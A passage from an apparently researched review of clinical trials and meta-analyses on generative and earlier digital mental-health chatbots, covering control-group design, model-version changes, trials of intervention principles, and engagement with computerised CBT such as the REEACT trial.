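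No second trial has settled the question. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reported in July that several trials in different clinical settings were finishing or about to start, and that Jacobson and Heinz had founded a company to bring Therabot into use. A month later, Valley News reported that Therabot was still available only in approved studies, and gave no new outcomes.

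### Other trials

A comparison with a wait list can't show whether Therabot's therapy training mattered or whether any fluent chatbot would have done as well. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) used a design that can separate these explanations in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*. They randomly assigned 185 adults to ChatMind, a generative chatbot built around solution-focused therapy, to ordinary ChatGPT, or to questionnaires alone. Comparing ChatMind with questionnaires alone is roughly equivalent to a wait-list trial, while comparing it with ChatGPT isolates what the therapeutic design adds. The pilot lasted only three weeks, so it provides little evidence about lasting benefit.

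The comparison with ChatGPT also has an unusual weakness because ChatGPT changes too. ChatMind's advantage could shrink after the trial just because OpenAI had made ChatGPT better at comforting people. Anyone reusing such a result needs to know which version of each chatbot the trial used.

A much longer trial found no benefit. *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a *JAMA Network Open* study of 400 people in the United States who were pregnant or had a baby under six months old, all of whom identified as members of a racial or ethnic minority. Half could use a generative chatbot about maternal health, and the other half received a children's book each month. After a year, the groups differed by 0.23 points on the PHQ-9 (95% confidence interval −1.05 to 0.59), so a benefit much larger than one point is unlikely.

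The maternal trial doesn't show that Therabot's benefit would also vanish against an active control. Therabot's participants had a diagnosis or a high clinical risk, whereas the entry criteria Yesil lists for the maternal trial don't include symptoms of depression. People who feel well at the start have little room to improve. *Rosie en Español, a Chatbot-Delivered Intervention for Spanish-Speaking, US-Based Latina Mothers*, a three-month pilot with 30 participants and a similar book control, reports low symptom scores in both groups at the start. The maternal chatbot also had a different purpose from Therabot's.

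In an exploratory analysis of the larger maternal trial, people who used the chatbot more slept longer but were also more anxious. Anxious people may have turned to it more often, or the conversations may have made them more anxious. This matters for the use of mediators because a company that took time spent with the chatbot as a sign of benefit could mistake a harmful update for an improvement.

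Other trials compare AI with human professionals. *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms* tested a chatbot for young adults on QQ, a Chinese messaging service, which participants could use only during scheduled sessions. Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring (2026), in *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*, replaced only the therapist's written feedback. They gave 263 participants feedback from either a human or an AI, telling some the truth about its source and misleading others. This six-group design can separate the quality of the feedback from people's expectations of AI. However, a psychologist reviewed the AI's feedback, so the results can't support sending it without review.

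The label "generative mental-health chatbot" covers an even more varied set of products. *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found 26 studies published by March 2025, including 14 randomised trials that it could pool. One of the 14 compared a chatbot with a nurse hotline for school parents in Hong Kong. Another measured anxiety among students who practised spoken English with a chatbot. In a third, ChatGPT answered questions from patients deciding whether to have a knee replacement, and physicians explained its answers.

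| Trial | Participants | Comparison | Length | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heinz and colleagues | 210 adults with depression, anxiety or eating-disorder risk | Wait list | 4 weeks with prompts, 4 without | Therabot: Falcon-7B and Llama 2-70B, fine-tuned |
| Kuta and colleagues | 185 adults | ChatGPT; questionnaires alone | 3 weeks | ChatMind, a generative chatbot |
| Maternal trial in Yesil | 400 pregnant people and new parents | Monthly children's books | 12 months | Generative chatbot; Yesil gives no model |
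| *Rosie en Español* | 30 Spanish-speaking mothers and pregnant women | Monthly children's books | 3 months | Rosie, an AI chatbot in Spanish |
| *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* | Young adults with anxiety symptoms | Human-delivered online therapy | Scheduled sessions | GPT-3.5-Turbo through Microsoft Copilot, October 2023 |
| Hong Kong trial in Zhang and colleagues | 124 school parents | Nurse hotline | 2 weeks | Unnamed hybrid of rules and a language model |
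| Knee-surgery trial in Zhang and colleagues | 55 patients | Control without a chatbot | 2 weeks | "ChatGPT 4.0", with physicians |

### Pooled results

A meta-analysis averages the results of several trials, giving more weight to the more precise ones. In the results below, a positive effect size favours the chatbot.

Zhang and colleagues found an average effect of 0.30 (95% confidence interval 0.004 to 0.59) across depression, anxiety and other problems. They left out trials in which the control group also used a chatbot, so their result compares having a chatbot with not having one and can't show whether one chatbot is better than another.

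Their prediction interval matters more than the confidence interval for a product that is about to change. A confidence interval describes uncertainty about the average effect, while a prediction interval describes where the true effect in a new, comparable study would probably lie. Here it ran from −0.85 to 1.67. With a standard deviation of five points, that range would stretch from a worsening of about 4 points to an improvement of about 8. Someone who knew only that a product was a generative mental-health chatbot could therefore predict almost nothing about its effect. A company replacing one model with its successor knows more, because much of the product stays the same, but how much this narrows the range is unknown and can't be determined from the average over 14 trials.

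*Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a later, larger meta-analysis, published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, that covered 20 randomised trials and found a smaller benefit. The average effect on depression was 0.21, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.41, but a more cautious calculation widened the interval to include zero. The effect on anxiety was 0.14, and its interval also included zero. The reviewers judged 14 of the 20 trials to be at high risk of bias and only two at low risk.

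Three other reviews cover more than one kind of chatbot, so they provide less evidence about generative models. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* reports an effect of 0.40 on depression across ten studies and almost none on anxiety across eight. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* includes an earlier analysis of 18 trials that found effects of 0.26 on depression and 0.19 on anxiety. Those trials compared chatbots with wait lists, books, usual care and several other controls, so the average effects are hard to interpret.

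The third, *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, reports results separately for different types of control. Among university students, chatbots did better than inactive or low-intensity controls by 0.41 for depression and 0.44 for anxiety. Two comparisons of a program called MYLO with another conversational program showed no reliable difference in depression, but the interval was wide enough to include both a moderate benefit and a moderate disadvantage. These results are consistent with much of the benefit coming from having any responsive program, but two comparisons involving a single product can't establish this.

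| Analysis | Controls | Depression | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 14 trials | No chatbot | 0.30 for all problems combined | Included in the 0.30 |
| 20-trial analysis in Yesil | Several kinds | 0.21 | 0.14, interval includes zero |
| *AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* | All controls pooled | 0.40 | 0.03, interval includes zero |
| 18-trial analysis in *The use of chatbots as interventions* | Several kinds | 0.26 | 0.19 |
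| *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents* | Inactive or low-intensity | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Same review | Another conversational program | No reliable difference | Two comparisons only |

*The effectiveness of CBT-based NLP-enabled AI conversational agents for mental health intervention* pooled 15 trials with 1,737 participants and found larger effects in the higher-quality studies, so poor trials do not always exaggerate the benefit. Any pooled average mixes many products and models, so it cannot establish the effect of a particular version.

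### What each design can support

Wait-list trials tend to show large effects for reasons that have little to do with the therapy. Participants know which group they are in and rate their own symptoms, so those who received the chatbot may report more improvement because they expect it. People on the wait list may put off seeking other help. The chatbot group also gets attention, daily reminders and something to do, in addition to any therapy.

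The choice of comparison group also affects what a company can learn from the trial after changing its model. Suppose two points of Tern's three-point benefit come from having something friendly to talk to and one point comes from the exercises. The new model is just as friendly but lets people skip the exercises. Tern's benefit over a waiting list falls from three points to two, a drop that a small trial could easily miss. Its benefit over a friendly chatbot with no exercises falls from one point to zero. The second comparison tests the part of the treatment that the change damaged, but detecting a one-point difference takes many more participants than detecting a three-point one.

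Short follow-up is a separate problem. The Therabot trial ended its comparison at eight weeks, but someone who feels better by then may be depressed again after six months. The 20 trials in Yesil's report rarely followed people beyond three months. A wait list makes long follow-up difficult because researchers can't reasonably keep people waiting for a year. An active control such as the children's books avoids this problem.

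Longer trials, however, are more likely to span a change of model. The maternal trial that Yesil summarises enrolled participants from October 2023 to December 2024 and followed each for 12 months, so the first participants finished before the last ones began. If the chatbot's supplier updated the model during those 26 months, the earliest and latest participants may have used different versions throughout, and the trial's result would be an average over both. Researchers can avoid this by fixing the version, but they then risk publishing a year of follow-up on a model that is no longer available.

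Supervision also limits the findings. Staff read messages in the Therabot trial, researchers controlled session times in the QQ trial, and a psychologist checked the feedback in the Swedish trial. Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, report a pilot with even more favourable conditions and no control group. They excluded people with recent suicidal thoughts and people already in psychotherapy. They paid participants $50 a week for using the chatbot for at least an hour, and clinicians reviewed every safety alert within two hours. Depression scores improved by 0.32 standard deviations in two weeks. The researchers present this as an exploratory signal because some of the change might have happened anyway, and they say the amount of use doesn't predict how much people would use the chatbot without payment.

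When the trial appeared, Heinz also said that no generative AI agent, his own included, was ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) quotes his team's warning that companion chatbots, however engaging, have not been trained or evaluated to treat clinical symptoms. The Therabot result thus gives little support for offering a general chatbot to unsupervised patients, even one that runs on a far more capable model.

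### Identifying the version

Readers need to know which model version produced a result to judge whether it still applies. *Development, system design, safety, and performance metrics of a conversational agent*, the paper on the MHAI chatbot that cites Therabot's effect sizes, also cites a review of 137 studies. All but one of them (99.3%) evaluated closed models without giving enough information to identify the version. The figure isn't specific to randomised trials, which may identify versions more often.

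Even people who look for the model version may accept too little detail. Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Based Chatbots and Agentic AI for Mental Health Counseling*, reviewed 20 studies, none of which reported a registered randomised trial. They recorded the "LLM and version" for each study, but the examples they gave (GPT-4, LLaMA and ChatGLM2) do not identify a specific snapshot. They call for more transparent reporting of both models and prompts.

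The QQ trial is an example of fuller reporting. *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms* names the model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, and the service that supplied it, Microsoft Copilot. It also gives the month of access, the model's knowledge cutoff date, and the open-source software that connected it to QQ. An appendix describes how the researchers instructed the chatbot to act as a therapist. These details cover much of the configuration, but the paper gives no snapshot identifier, and Microsoft's own instructions and filters remain unknown. The paper appeared in May 2026, 31 months after the date it gives for the model.

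Two reporting guidelines address the gap. CONSORT-AI, published in 2020, extends the standard checklist for randomised trials to treatments that involve AI. Under it, researchers should report which version of the algorithm they used and how people interacted with it. CHART, published in 2025, covers studies that evaluate the health advice of generative chatbots. Researchers following it should report the model's name, version identifier and date of release or last update, along with the prompts and the dates and route of access. The route matters because the configuration around a model can depend on it.

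A single identifier is enough only if the product stayed the same throughout the study. Graupensperger and colleagues report enrolling 125 people in three successive cohorts and refining the chatbot between them, which is a sensible way to develop a prototype. Their main analysis, however, estimates one average improvement for all participants. Only the third cohort used the most refined prototype, so the figure of 0.32 averages results from three versions, two of which the developers had replaced by the end of the pilot.

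## Trials that compare versions, and the case that evidence belongs to the therapy

Randomising people between the old and new versions of a chatbot is the most direct way to find out whether the new one works as well. Researchers have rarely done this with health chatbots. The trials that come closest either change something other than the underlying model or measure something other than recovery.

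### Woebot with and without generative AI

Woebot Health, the company behind the scripted chatbot Woebot, ran one of these trials in October 2023 and reported it in *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025). For two weeks, 81 American adults had a version with generative elements and 79 had a rule-based version of the same product. Both versions asked how the user felt and why, then offered either an exercise for challenging negative thoughts or a gratitude journal. The generative version ran on OpenAI's text-davinci-003, except for the journal, which used another model. Software between the users and the models kept messages that suggested an intention to harm oneself or others from reaching the models, redirected off-topic messages, and checked each reply before the user saw it.

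| Measure | Generative version | Rule-based version |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (scale from 8 to 32) | 23.5 | 24.0 |
| Bond with the chatbot after three days (1 to 5) | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Bond at the end (1 to 5) | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| User agreed that the chatbot had understood the problem | 98% | 69% |
| Days of use | 10 | 9 |
| Sessions | 10.7 | 12.7 |
| Conversational exchanges | 267 | 342 |

The generative version was much better at describing people's problems back to them, but its users had about a fifth fewer exchanges with it. Campellone and colleagues suggest that this version may be more efficient, though fewer exchanges could also mean that people were doing less of the therapy.

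No participant had a serious adverse event or an adverse event related to the product. Staff read all 2,207 generated replies and found none that gave medical advice, offered a diagnosis, used offensive language or answered an off-topic question. That result depends on how the company defined failure. When a user wrote only about being hungover, Woebot replied that drinking too much "can mean having a good time and creating memories". The reviewers recorded this as undesired behaviour, but it broke none of the rules they were scoring.

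The trial could not have detected a difference in symptoms because its outcomes did not include depression or anxiety scores. Its sample was also too small for firm conclusions about the outcomes it did include. If the company had added the PHQ-9, the trial would have had an 80% chance, with 80 people per group, of detecting a difference of about 0.44 standard deviations, or 2.2 points if the standard deviation is five. A company would need about 390 people per group to have the same chance of detecting that a new version of Tern had lost one of its three points of benefit.

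Two-thirds of the generative group correctly guessed which version they had, but only one-third of the rule-based group did. If everyone picked one of the two versions, about two-thirds of each group thought they had the generative one, so people could hardly tell the versions apart. Expectations, a problem in every wait-list trial, would then have affected both groups about equally, which makes this feature of the design worth copying.

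### Different instructions and different models

A much smaller change to the product may have had a larger effect in a trial with 60 Afghan women. In *GPT Chatbots for Alleviating Anxiety and Depression*, Sahab, Haqbeen and colleagues (2025) gave 20 women an hour with GPT-4 and another 20 an hour with the same model instructed to be a supportive listener. It was to use simple, empathetic language, withhold judgement and avoid pushy questions. The remaining 20 waited. All 60 filled in a questionnaire on anxiety and depression, scored from 0 to 42, before the chat and a week after it.

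Average distress fell by 2.6 points in the supportive-listener group and rose by 3.15 points in the group that used GPT-4 without instructions. Differences between the two versions' replies in the transcripts may explain this. When a participant said she was depressed, the uninstructed version replied that it was "unable to provide the help that you need" and recommended a professional or a trusted person. The supportive listener also recommended a professional but offered to keep talking.

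The gap of 5.75 points probably overstates the difference between the versions. The supportive-listener group happened to start 2.3 points higher, and high scores tend to fall on their own. A week after the chat, the two groups were 3.45 points apart. Scores in the waiting group also rose, by 1.65 points, so it is unclear whether the uninstructed version did any harm. The trial had only 20 people per group and tested a single conversation, so it is better evidence that instructions can affect scores than of how large the effect is.

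The ChatMind trial changed more of the product but found a smaller difference. Kuta and colleagues report that PHQ-9 scores fell by 2.67 points more with ChatMind's solution-focused therapy, and by 2.47 points more with ordinary ChatGPT, than among people who only filled in questionnaires. The direct comparison favoured ChatMind by 0.19 points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 2.6 points in its favour to 2.2 points against it. Only 39% of the ChatMind group completed all nine sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group.

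The ChatGPT group also used two models. The free service ran on GPT-4o until a user reached the message limit, then switched to the smaller GPT-4o-mini. The heaviest users therefore got the largest share of their replies from GPT-4o-mini, and an analyst could not separate the effect of that model from the effect of heavy use.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, randomised 1,298 people in the United Kingdom to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Participants had to work out what might be wrong in invented medical cases and whether to seek care. Given the cases directly, GPT-4o recommended the right course of action 65% of the time and Llama 3 49% of the time. This gap nearly disappeared when people used the models. No group using a model was right more than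 about 44% of the time, and none differed clearly from the control group.

The choice of model may have mattered on the other task, naming possible illnesses. GPT-4o's users named between 0.42 and 0.54 relevant conditions on average, and Command R+'s users named between 0.34 and 0.43 (95% confidence intervals). These intervals barely overlap, but Bean and colleagues compared each model with the control group, not with the other models. Nobody in the study was ill, so it can't show how a change of model affects health.

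Researchers can also randomise each conversation instead of each person. *CNS-Obsidian* (2025) describes a three-month trial at a New York hospital in which neurosurgery staff consulted either a specialised model or GPT-4o about each case, without knowing which. This design gets more data from each user when someone can judge each answer separately. It suits therapy less well, because a person who talked to both models over eight weeks would have a single PHQ-9 result reflecting both.

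### Comparing types of chatbot across trials

Few trials compare versions directly, so reviewers compare results across trials of different kinds of chatbot. Feng, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, reviewed 31 trials in adolescents and young adults and examined whether the effect varied with how the chatbot produces its replies. For mental distress overall, generative chatbots had the largest average effect, followed by retrieval-based chatbots, which choose from stored replies, and then rule-based ones. For depression, retrieval-based chatbots had the strongest and most reliable effect. The estimate for generative chatbots was potentially large, but its confidence interval included zero.

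Only three of the 31 trials tested generative systems, and one of those also appears in the review's list of rule-based chatbots. Another strongly influenced some results. In the analysis of negative emotions, chance could not explain 83% of the variation between trials, but this figure fell to zero when the reviewers left that trial out. They rated the certainty of the evidence as low or very low.

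*The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots* (Du, Ren and colleagues, 2025) compared nine studies of rule-based chatbots with six of chatbots built on language models. For depression, the language models had an advantage of 0.095 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.565 to 0.754, so the data can't rule out a substantial difference in either direction. For anxiety, the advantage was 0.525 standard deviations, and the interval also included zero.

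Even a precise difference between two sets of trials would be weaker evidence than a difference within one trial, because the chatbots were not randomly assigned to participants or control groups. In Du and colleagues' anxiety data, three of the five language-model studies used human care as the control, while most of the rule-based studies used books or no treatment. Suppose two chatbots are equally good and their users both improve by six points. If one is compared with people on a waiting list who improve by three points, and the other with nurses' patients who improve by five, the first will seem three times as effective.

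Like Zhang and colleagues, Feng and colleagues left out any trial whose control group used another chatbot, although that design compares chatbots most fairly. Du and colleagues left out interventions longer than 26 weeks, partly because the AI might change in that time.

### Trials of intervention principles

Some researchers argue that a trial's findings are evidence about the therapy, not the software that delivers it. Jacobson's view that Therabot stays much the same when its model changes is similar. Mohr, Schueller and colleagues made a detailed version of this argument for health apps and websites in *Trials of Intervention Principles* (2015), years before generative chatbots. They object to the usual practice of keeping an app unchanged throughout a trial, because it preserves faults that the first users have already found and the app is often out of date by the time the results appear.

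During the trial of *CNS-Obsidian*, multiple-choice tests suggested that a longer-trained model might be better, but the developers kept the original for consistency. *IDEAS (Integrate, Design, Assess, and Share)*, a guide to developing digital health programmes, accepts that developers may need to refine a product during its trial, but warns that large changes threaten the validity of the result.

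Mohr and colleagues propose treating a trial as a test of a principle, meaning a set of rules for how certain behavioural strategies, delivered through technology, lead to an outcome. Before the trial, researchers write a principle statement that names the aim, the strategies and any software features they consider essential. They must keep these fixed but may improve the rest during the trial if they report each change.

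Their example is MyFitnessPal, an app for losing weight through goal setting, self-monitoring and feedback. The developers could add a barcode scanner halfway through a trial, because it makes logging meals easier without changing those strategies. Adding a social network would probably change too much, because advice from other users and feeling accountable to them could explain the weight loss instead. For Tern, the statement might say that the chatbot helps people plan activities and challenge negative thoughts to reduce depression. A new underlying model would then seem to be permitted, as a change in how the chatbot delivers those exercises.

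This argument has strengths. Without it, every bug fix would invalidate the trial evidence, and the FDA used similar reasoning when it authorised reSET, an addiction app, based on a trial of its predecessor. The Afghan trial also partly fits the argument, since both chat groups used the same model and the difference in their results came from the approach to listening.

But Mohr and colleagues do not assume that all versions of an app work equally well. They treat the version as something that may alter the effect, and suggest a model that in simplified form is:

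effect of a version = β × version factor × usage factor

Here β is the effect of the best possible version on someone who uses it fully, and each factor lies between 0 and 1. If β is 4 points, the version factor 0.75 and the usage factor 0.8, the effect is 2.4 points. If an update lowers the version factor to 0.5, the effect falls to 1.6 points, although the principle is as sound as before. Researchers can estimate the new factor only from people who used the new version. Mohr and colleagues therefore suggest a cumulative trial, a series of smaller trials in which successive versions each face a control group. They offer the equation as an illustration that needs refining. One flaw is that, in its full form, someone who never opens the app still has a usage factor of one half.

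They also assume that changes are usually small and infrequent, because changing software is expensive, and that investigators decide on each change after noticing a problem. Neither assumption holds when a supplier retires a model on a date it chooses and replaces the source of every reply at once. They warn that several individually harmless changes can together undermine a trial, and advise comparing each proposed version with the first one as well as the previous one. This warning applies more strongly to chatbots than to the apps they had in mind. A chatbot's fourth model may differ greatly from the one in the trial even if it differs little from the third.

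The argument also holds only if the principle is what helps people. Mohr and colleagues write that the strongest test of a principle is to withhold it from some participants, and the ChatMind trial came close to doing so. People who used ChatGPT without a solution-focused programme improved about as much as people who had one, though the interval does not rule out a real difference. If a larger trial confirmed this, ChatMind's benefit would have to come from something the two chatbots share, such as fluent and attentive conversation. That quality comes largely from the underlying model, so the evidence would depend on the part that suppliers keep replacing.

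### Therapists and model versions

Few people who start cognitive behavioural therapy see a therapist who took part in a trial of it. Clinicians still rely on those trials because manuals, training, supervision and checks on recorded sessions keep the treatment recognisable from one therapist to another. Mohr and colleagues doubt that these methods ever make a psychological treatment as uniform as a drug, and note that ordinary services rarely deliver one exactly as it was delivered in the trial. If medicine accepts this much variation among therapists, it may seem unfair to demand a new trial whenever a chatbot's underlying model changes.

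A psychotherapy trial usually employs several therapists, so its result is an average over all of them, and researchers can measure how much they vary. A chatbot trial with a fixed version is more like a trial with a single therapist.

Suppose therapists account for 5% of the variation in their patients' outcomes, a typical estimate in psychotherapy research. If PHQ-9 scores have a standard deviation of five points, their variance is 25. Therapists account for 1.25 of that, so the standard deviation between therapists is about 1.1 points. If a clinic replaced all 20 of its therapists, the average outcome would shift by less than 0.7 points in 95% of cases, because good and bad replacements would largely cancel out. If the clinic had only one therapist and replaced that person, the shift could be as large as 3.1 points, which is more than Tern's whole benefit.

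An update is like the second case, since every user gets the new model. Nobody yet knows whether models differ as much as therapists do. Two successive models given the same instructions may be more alike than two therapists are, or the supplier may have changed how the new model responds to distress. Measuring how much models differ would take a trial that compares several of them, as Bean and colleagues' did, but with patients who have the symptoms themselves instead of invented cases.

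Problems with an update may also be harder to notice than problems with a therapist. A clinic can compare one therapist's patients with those other therapists treated in the same months. Once an update has reached everyone, a company can compare its users only with earlier ones, who may have been less ill or joined at a different time of year.

A company can test a new model in many practice sessions before any patient uses it, whereas a supervisor hears only a small fraction of a therapist's sessions, usually after they have ended. Kuhlmeier, Hanschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression*, used artificial users and clinical experts to examine how well a GPT-4o chatbot delivered behavioural activation, a treatment that helps depressed people return to rewarding activities. A company could repeat such a check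 after each update to see whether the chatbot still follows the treatment manual, but the check would not show whether patients still do the exercises or benefit from them. For example, the two versions of Woebot offered the same exercises, yet people used them differently.

### When the model chooses the therapy

Some generative chatbots select techniques without following a manual, so their fidelity to one cannot be checked. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied a Slingshot AI chatbot in 299 adults with at least moderate depression or anxiety. The chatbot drew on ten families of therapeutic technique, and the mix varied with the user's symptoms. People with more severe symptoms received a larger share of clinical content, although the model had no access to their questionnaire scores.

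By ten weeks, depression had fallen by an average of 0.93 standard deviations, but the study had no control group, and the researchers classified 57% of participants as not responding. The average is therefore weak evidence about which techniques helped, or whether any did. Nobody could predict from this study whether users would do better or worse if the next model used a different mix of techniques.

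A principle statement would not solve the problem. If it listed all ten families and left the choice to the model, almost any model would comply, including one that gave severely depressed people only pleasant conversation. If it specified which users should receive which techniques, a new model might well violate it. Mohr and colleagues hold that researchers usually cannot change the behavioural strategies during a trial and still draw conclusions from it. By that standard, a new model that substantially shifts the mix of techniques changes both the therapy and its delivery.

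The case for carrying trial evidence over from one version to the next is therefore stronger for a product like the generative Woebot, whose developers fixed the exercises and let the model write replies within them.

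## Earlier digital programmes: from trials to new users and ordinary care

Computerised cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) leads people through a fixed course of lessons and exercises. Researchers were testing such programmes in the early 2000s, long before generative chatbots. The benefit has sometimes shrunk or disappeared when the people and the setting changed, even though the therapy and the software stayed much the same, which should have made it easy for the evidence to carry over.

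### The REEACT trial

By 2009 two computerised CBT programmes for depression looked like sound choices for Britain's National Health Service. Beating the Blues, a commercial product, has an introductory video and eight sessions of about 50 minutes each. MoodGYM, which the Australian National University offers free, has five weekly modules and a week of revision. Trials led by the developers had found that both programmes reduced depression, and NICE endorsed computerised CBT as an initial treatment. An official appraisal in 2006 was more cautious and asked for an independent evaluation.

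That evaluation was the REEACT trial, reported in *Computerised cognitive behaviour therapy (cCBT) as treatment for depression in primary care* (Gilbody, Littlewood and colleagues, 2015). It recruited 691 adults with PHQ-9 scores of at least 10 from 83 general practices in England. The researchers randomly assigned 210 to Beating the Blues added to their doctor's usual care, 242 to MoodGYM added to usual care, and 239 to usual care alone. Technicians telephoned the programme users to encourage them and solve computer problems, but did not give therapy.

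After four months, 50% of the Beating the Blues group, 49% of the MoodGYM group and 44% of the usual-care group still scored 10 or more. The 95% confidence intervals make it unlikely that Beating the Blues improved average scores by more than about 0.5 points over usual care, or MoodGYM by more than about 1.1. Almost a quarter of participants had dropped out by then, but the result was similar whether the researchers assumed that all had recovered or that none had. The MoodGYM group did somewhat better than the usual-care group at 12 months, but the difference was no longer clear at 24 months.

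Most participants hardly used the programmes. About four in five logged in at least once, but the median participant completed two of the eight Beating the Blues sessions or one of the six MoodGYM sessions. Gilbody and colleagues conclude that the main problem was low use rather than a lack of efficacy. This is plausible, but the trial can't prove it, because participants were not randomised to complete more or fewer sessions.

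Other explanations are possible. The comparison was demanding because 84% of the usual-care patients whose records the researchers examined received medication for depression, and 19% of that group reported using some form of computerised CBT. Some earlier trials also gave users more help. In one trial of Beating the Blues, a health professional was there in person to make sure patients could use the program. If human supervision is part of the configuration, REEACT tested a different version from that trial, even though the software was the same.

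*Patient experience of computerised therapy for depression in primary care* (Knowles, Lovell and colleagues, 2015) reports interviews with 36 participants in the REEACT trial. Some liked the anonymity and flexibility, while others could not or would not accept therapy without human contact. Patients also described how hard it was to keep logging in while depressed, so a programme that requires effort may lose the people who need it most.

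*Effect of Computer-Assisted Cognitive Behavior Therapy vs Usual Care on Depression*, a trial of 175 primary-care patients, found remission rates more than twice as high with computer-assisted therapy as with usual care alone, so the general-practice setting doesn't by itself rule out a benefit. That treatment used a computer program to reduce the clinician time needed, whereas REEACT's programmes involved no clinician.

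### Use inside and outside trials

Even REEACT's participants had agreed to join a study, filled in questionnaires and received phone calls, unlike people who download an app on their own. In *Objective User Engagement With Mental Health Apps*, Baumel, Muench and colleagues (2019) examined 93 Android apps with at least 10,000 installations each, using data from an independent company that tracks app use. For the median app, only 3.3% of the people who opened it on the day they installed it opened it on day 30. This figure can understate the share still using the app, because it excludes someone who opened it on days 29 and 31 but not on day 30.

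The figure could also be low because the popular apps differ from the ones researchers choose to test. Baumel, Edan and Kane (2019), in *Is there a trial bias impacting user engagement with unguided e-mental health*, avoided this problem by comparing use of the same programmes inside and outside research. In 11 comparisons where researchers had recruited participants and assessed them before and after, the median programme was used 4.06 times as much in the study as in the real world. In three papers that only recorded the behaviour of ordinary users, the ratio was between 0.84 and 1.27, which suggests the two ways of measuring use agree reasonably well.

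The comparison excluded studies that paid people to use the programme or had staff remind them to, according to a summary of the work by Baumel, Edan and Kane, so neither explains the fourfold gap. Recruitment, contact with researchers and regular questionnaires may be enough to change behaviour, or trials may attract people who would have used the programme more anyway.

Sanatkar, Baldwin and colleagues (2021), in *e-Mental Health Program Usage Patterns in Randomized Controlled Trials*, studied myCompass, an Australian self-help programme that was open to the public while a trial of it was running. Trial participants and public users saw the same advice on how much to use it, and both could set their own reminders. Over seven weeks, the 231 people in the trial's treatment group logged in 11 times on average, compared with four times for 8,391 public users. The trial average includes 73 people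 who never registered, and those who did register logged in about 16 times on average.

*Beyond the Trial* (Fleming, Bavin and colleagues, 2018) reviewed published data on self-help programmes after their release. The share of users who finished ranged from 0.5% to 28.6%, according to *Using Cluster Analysis to Explore Engagement and e-Attainment as Emergent Behavior*. A company therefore can't assume that completion will fall by a standard amount when a programme moves from a trial to the public.

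Less use does not always mean less improvement, either. Sanatkar and colleagues cite an earlier study of MoodGYM in which public users completed fewer modules than trial participants but reported similar reductions in symptoms. Perhaps the first modules provide most of the benefit, or people stop when they feel better. The public users who stayed long enough to report their symptoms may also have been the ones who were improving.

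### Guidance and severity

Karyotaki and her collaborators have collected the original records of individual participants from many trials of internet-based CBT. These records let a meta-analysis estimate how the effect varies with characteristics such as severity, which is difficult from published averages. *Internet-based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression* (Karyotaki, Efthimiou and colleagues, 2021) analysed data from 8,107 people in 36 trials. Therapy counted as guided if a professional or trained layperson helped people with its content, and as unguided if they received only automated or technical support. By this definition, the telephone calls in REEACT would not count as guidance.

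| Average benefit in PHQ-9 points after treatment | Compared with usual care | Compared with a waiting list |
|---|---|---|
| Guided therapy | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| Unguided therapy | 0.9 | 2.5 |

Guidance added 0.8 points on average (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 1.4). Participants completed 76% of sessions in guided therapy and 54% in unguided therapy. At six and twelve months, the analysis found no clear difference between the two. The choice of comparison group mattered more than guidance did. Unguided therapy looks almost three times as effective against a waiting list as against usual care. A service that already offers good care can therefore expect less from an unguided programme than its wait-list trials suggest.

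Publication bias may make the benefit of unguided therapy look larger than it is. *Exploring the Role of Persuasive Design in Unguided Internet-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* pooled 34 depression trials and found an average effect size of 0.31, which fell to 0.23 after a correction for studies that probably went unpublished. Assuming a standard deviation of five points, an effect of 0.23 is a little over one point on the PHQ-9.

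Karyotaki and colleagues found that guidance helped more when people began with more severe depression. Among those with initial PHQ-9 scores of 5 to 9, they found little or no difference between guided and unguided therapy, though the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a worthwhile one. Among people with moderate depression, 46% of those with guidance at least halved their symptoms, compared with 39% of those without. For moderately severe depression, the figures were 55% and 40%.

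Two earlier analyses by Karyotaki's group, both described in *Current state of scientific evidence on Internet-based interventions*, seem to disagree about severity, but their findings can both be true because one covered self-guided therapy and the other guided therapy. The first pooled 3,876 people from 13 trials and found a small benefit, with an effect size of 0.27. The second covered 4,889 people from 24 trials and found that those who were more depressed at the start were more likely to reach remission after treatment. *Diminishing Effects After Recurrent Use of Self-Guided Internet-Based Interventions in Depression* contrasts this with the finding that self-guided therapy works regardless of severity, and calls the evidence ambiguous. If guided therapy helps more when depression is more severe, and self-guided therapy helps equally at any severity, the gap between them should widen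 with severity, as it did in the 2021 analysis.

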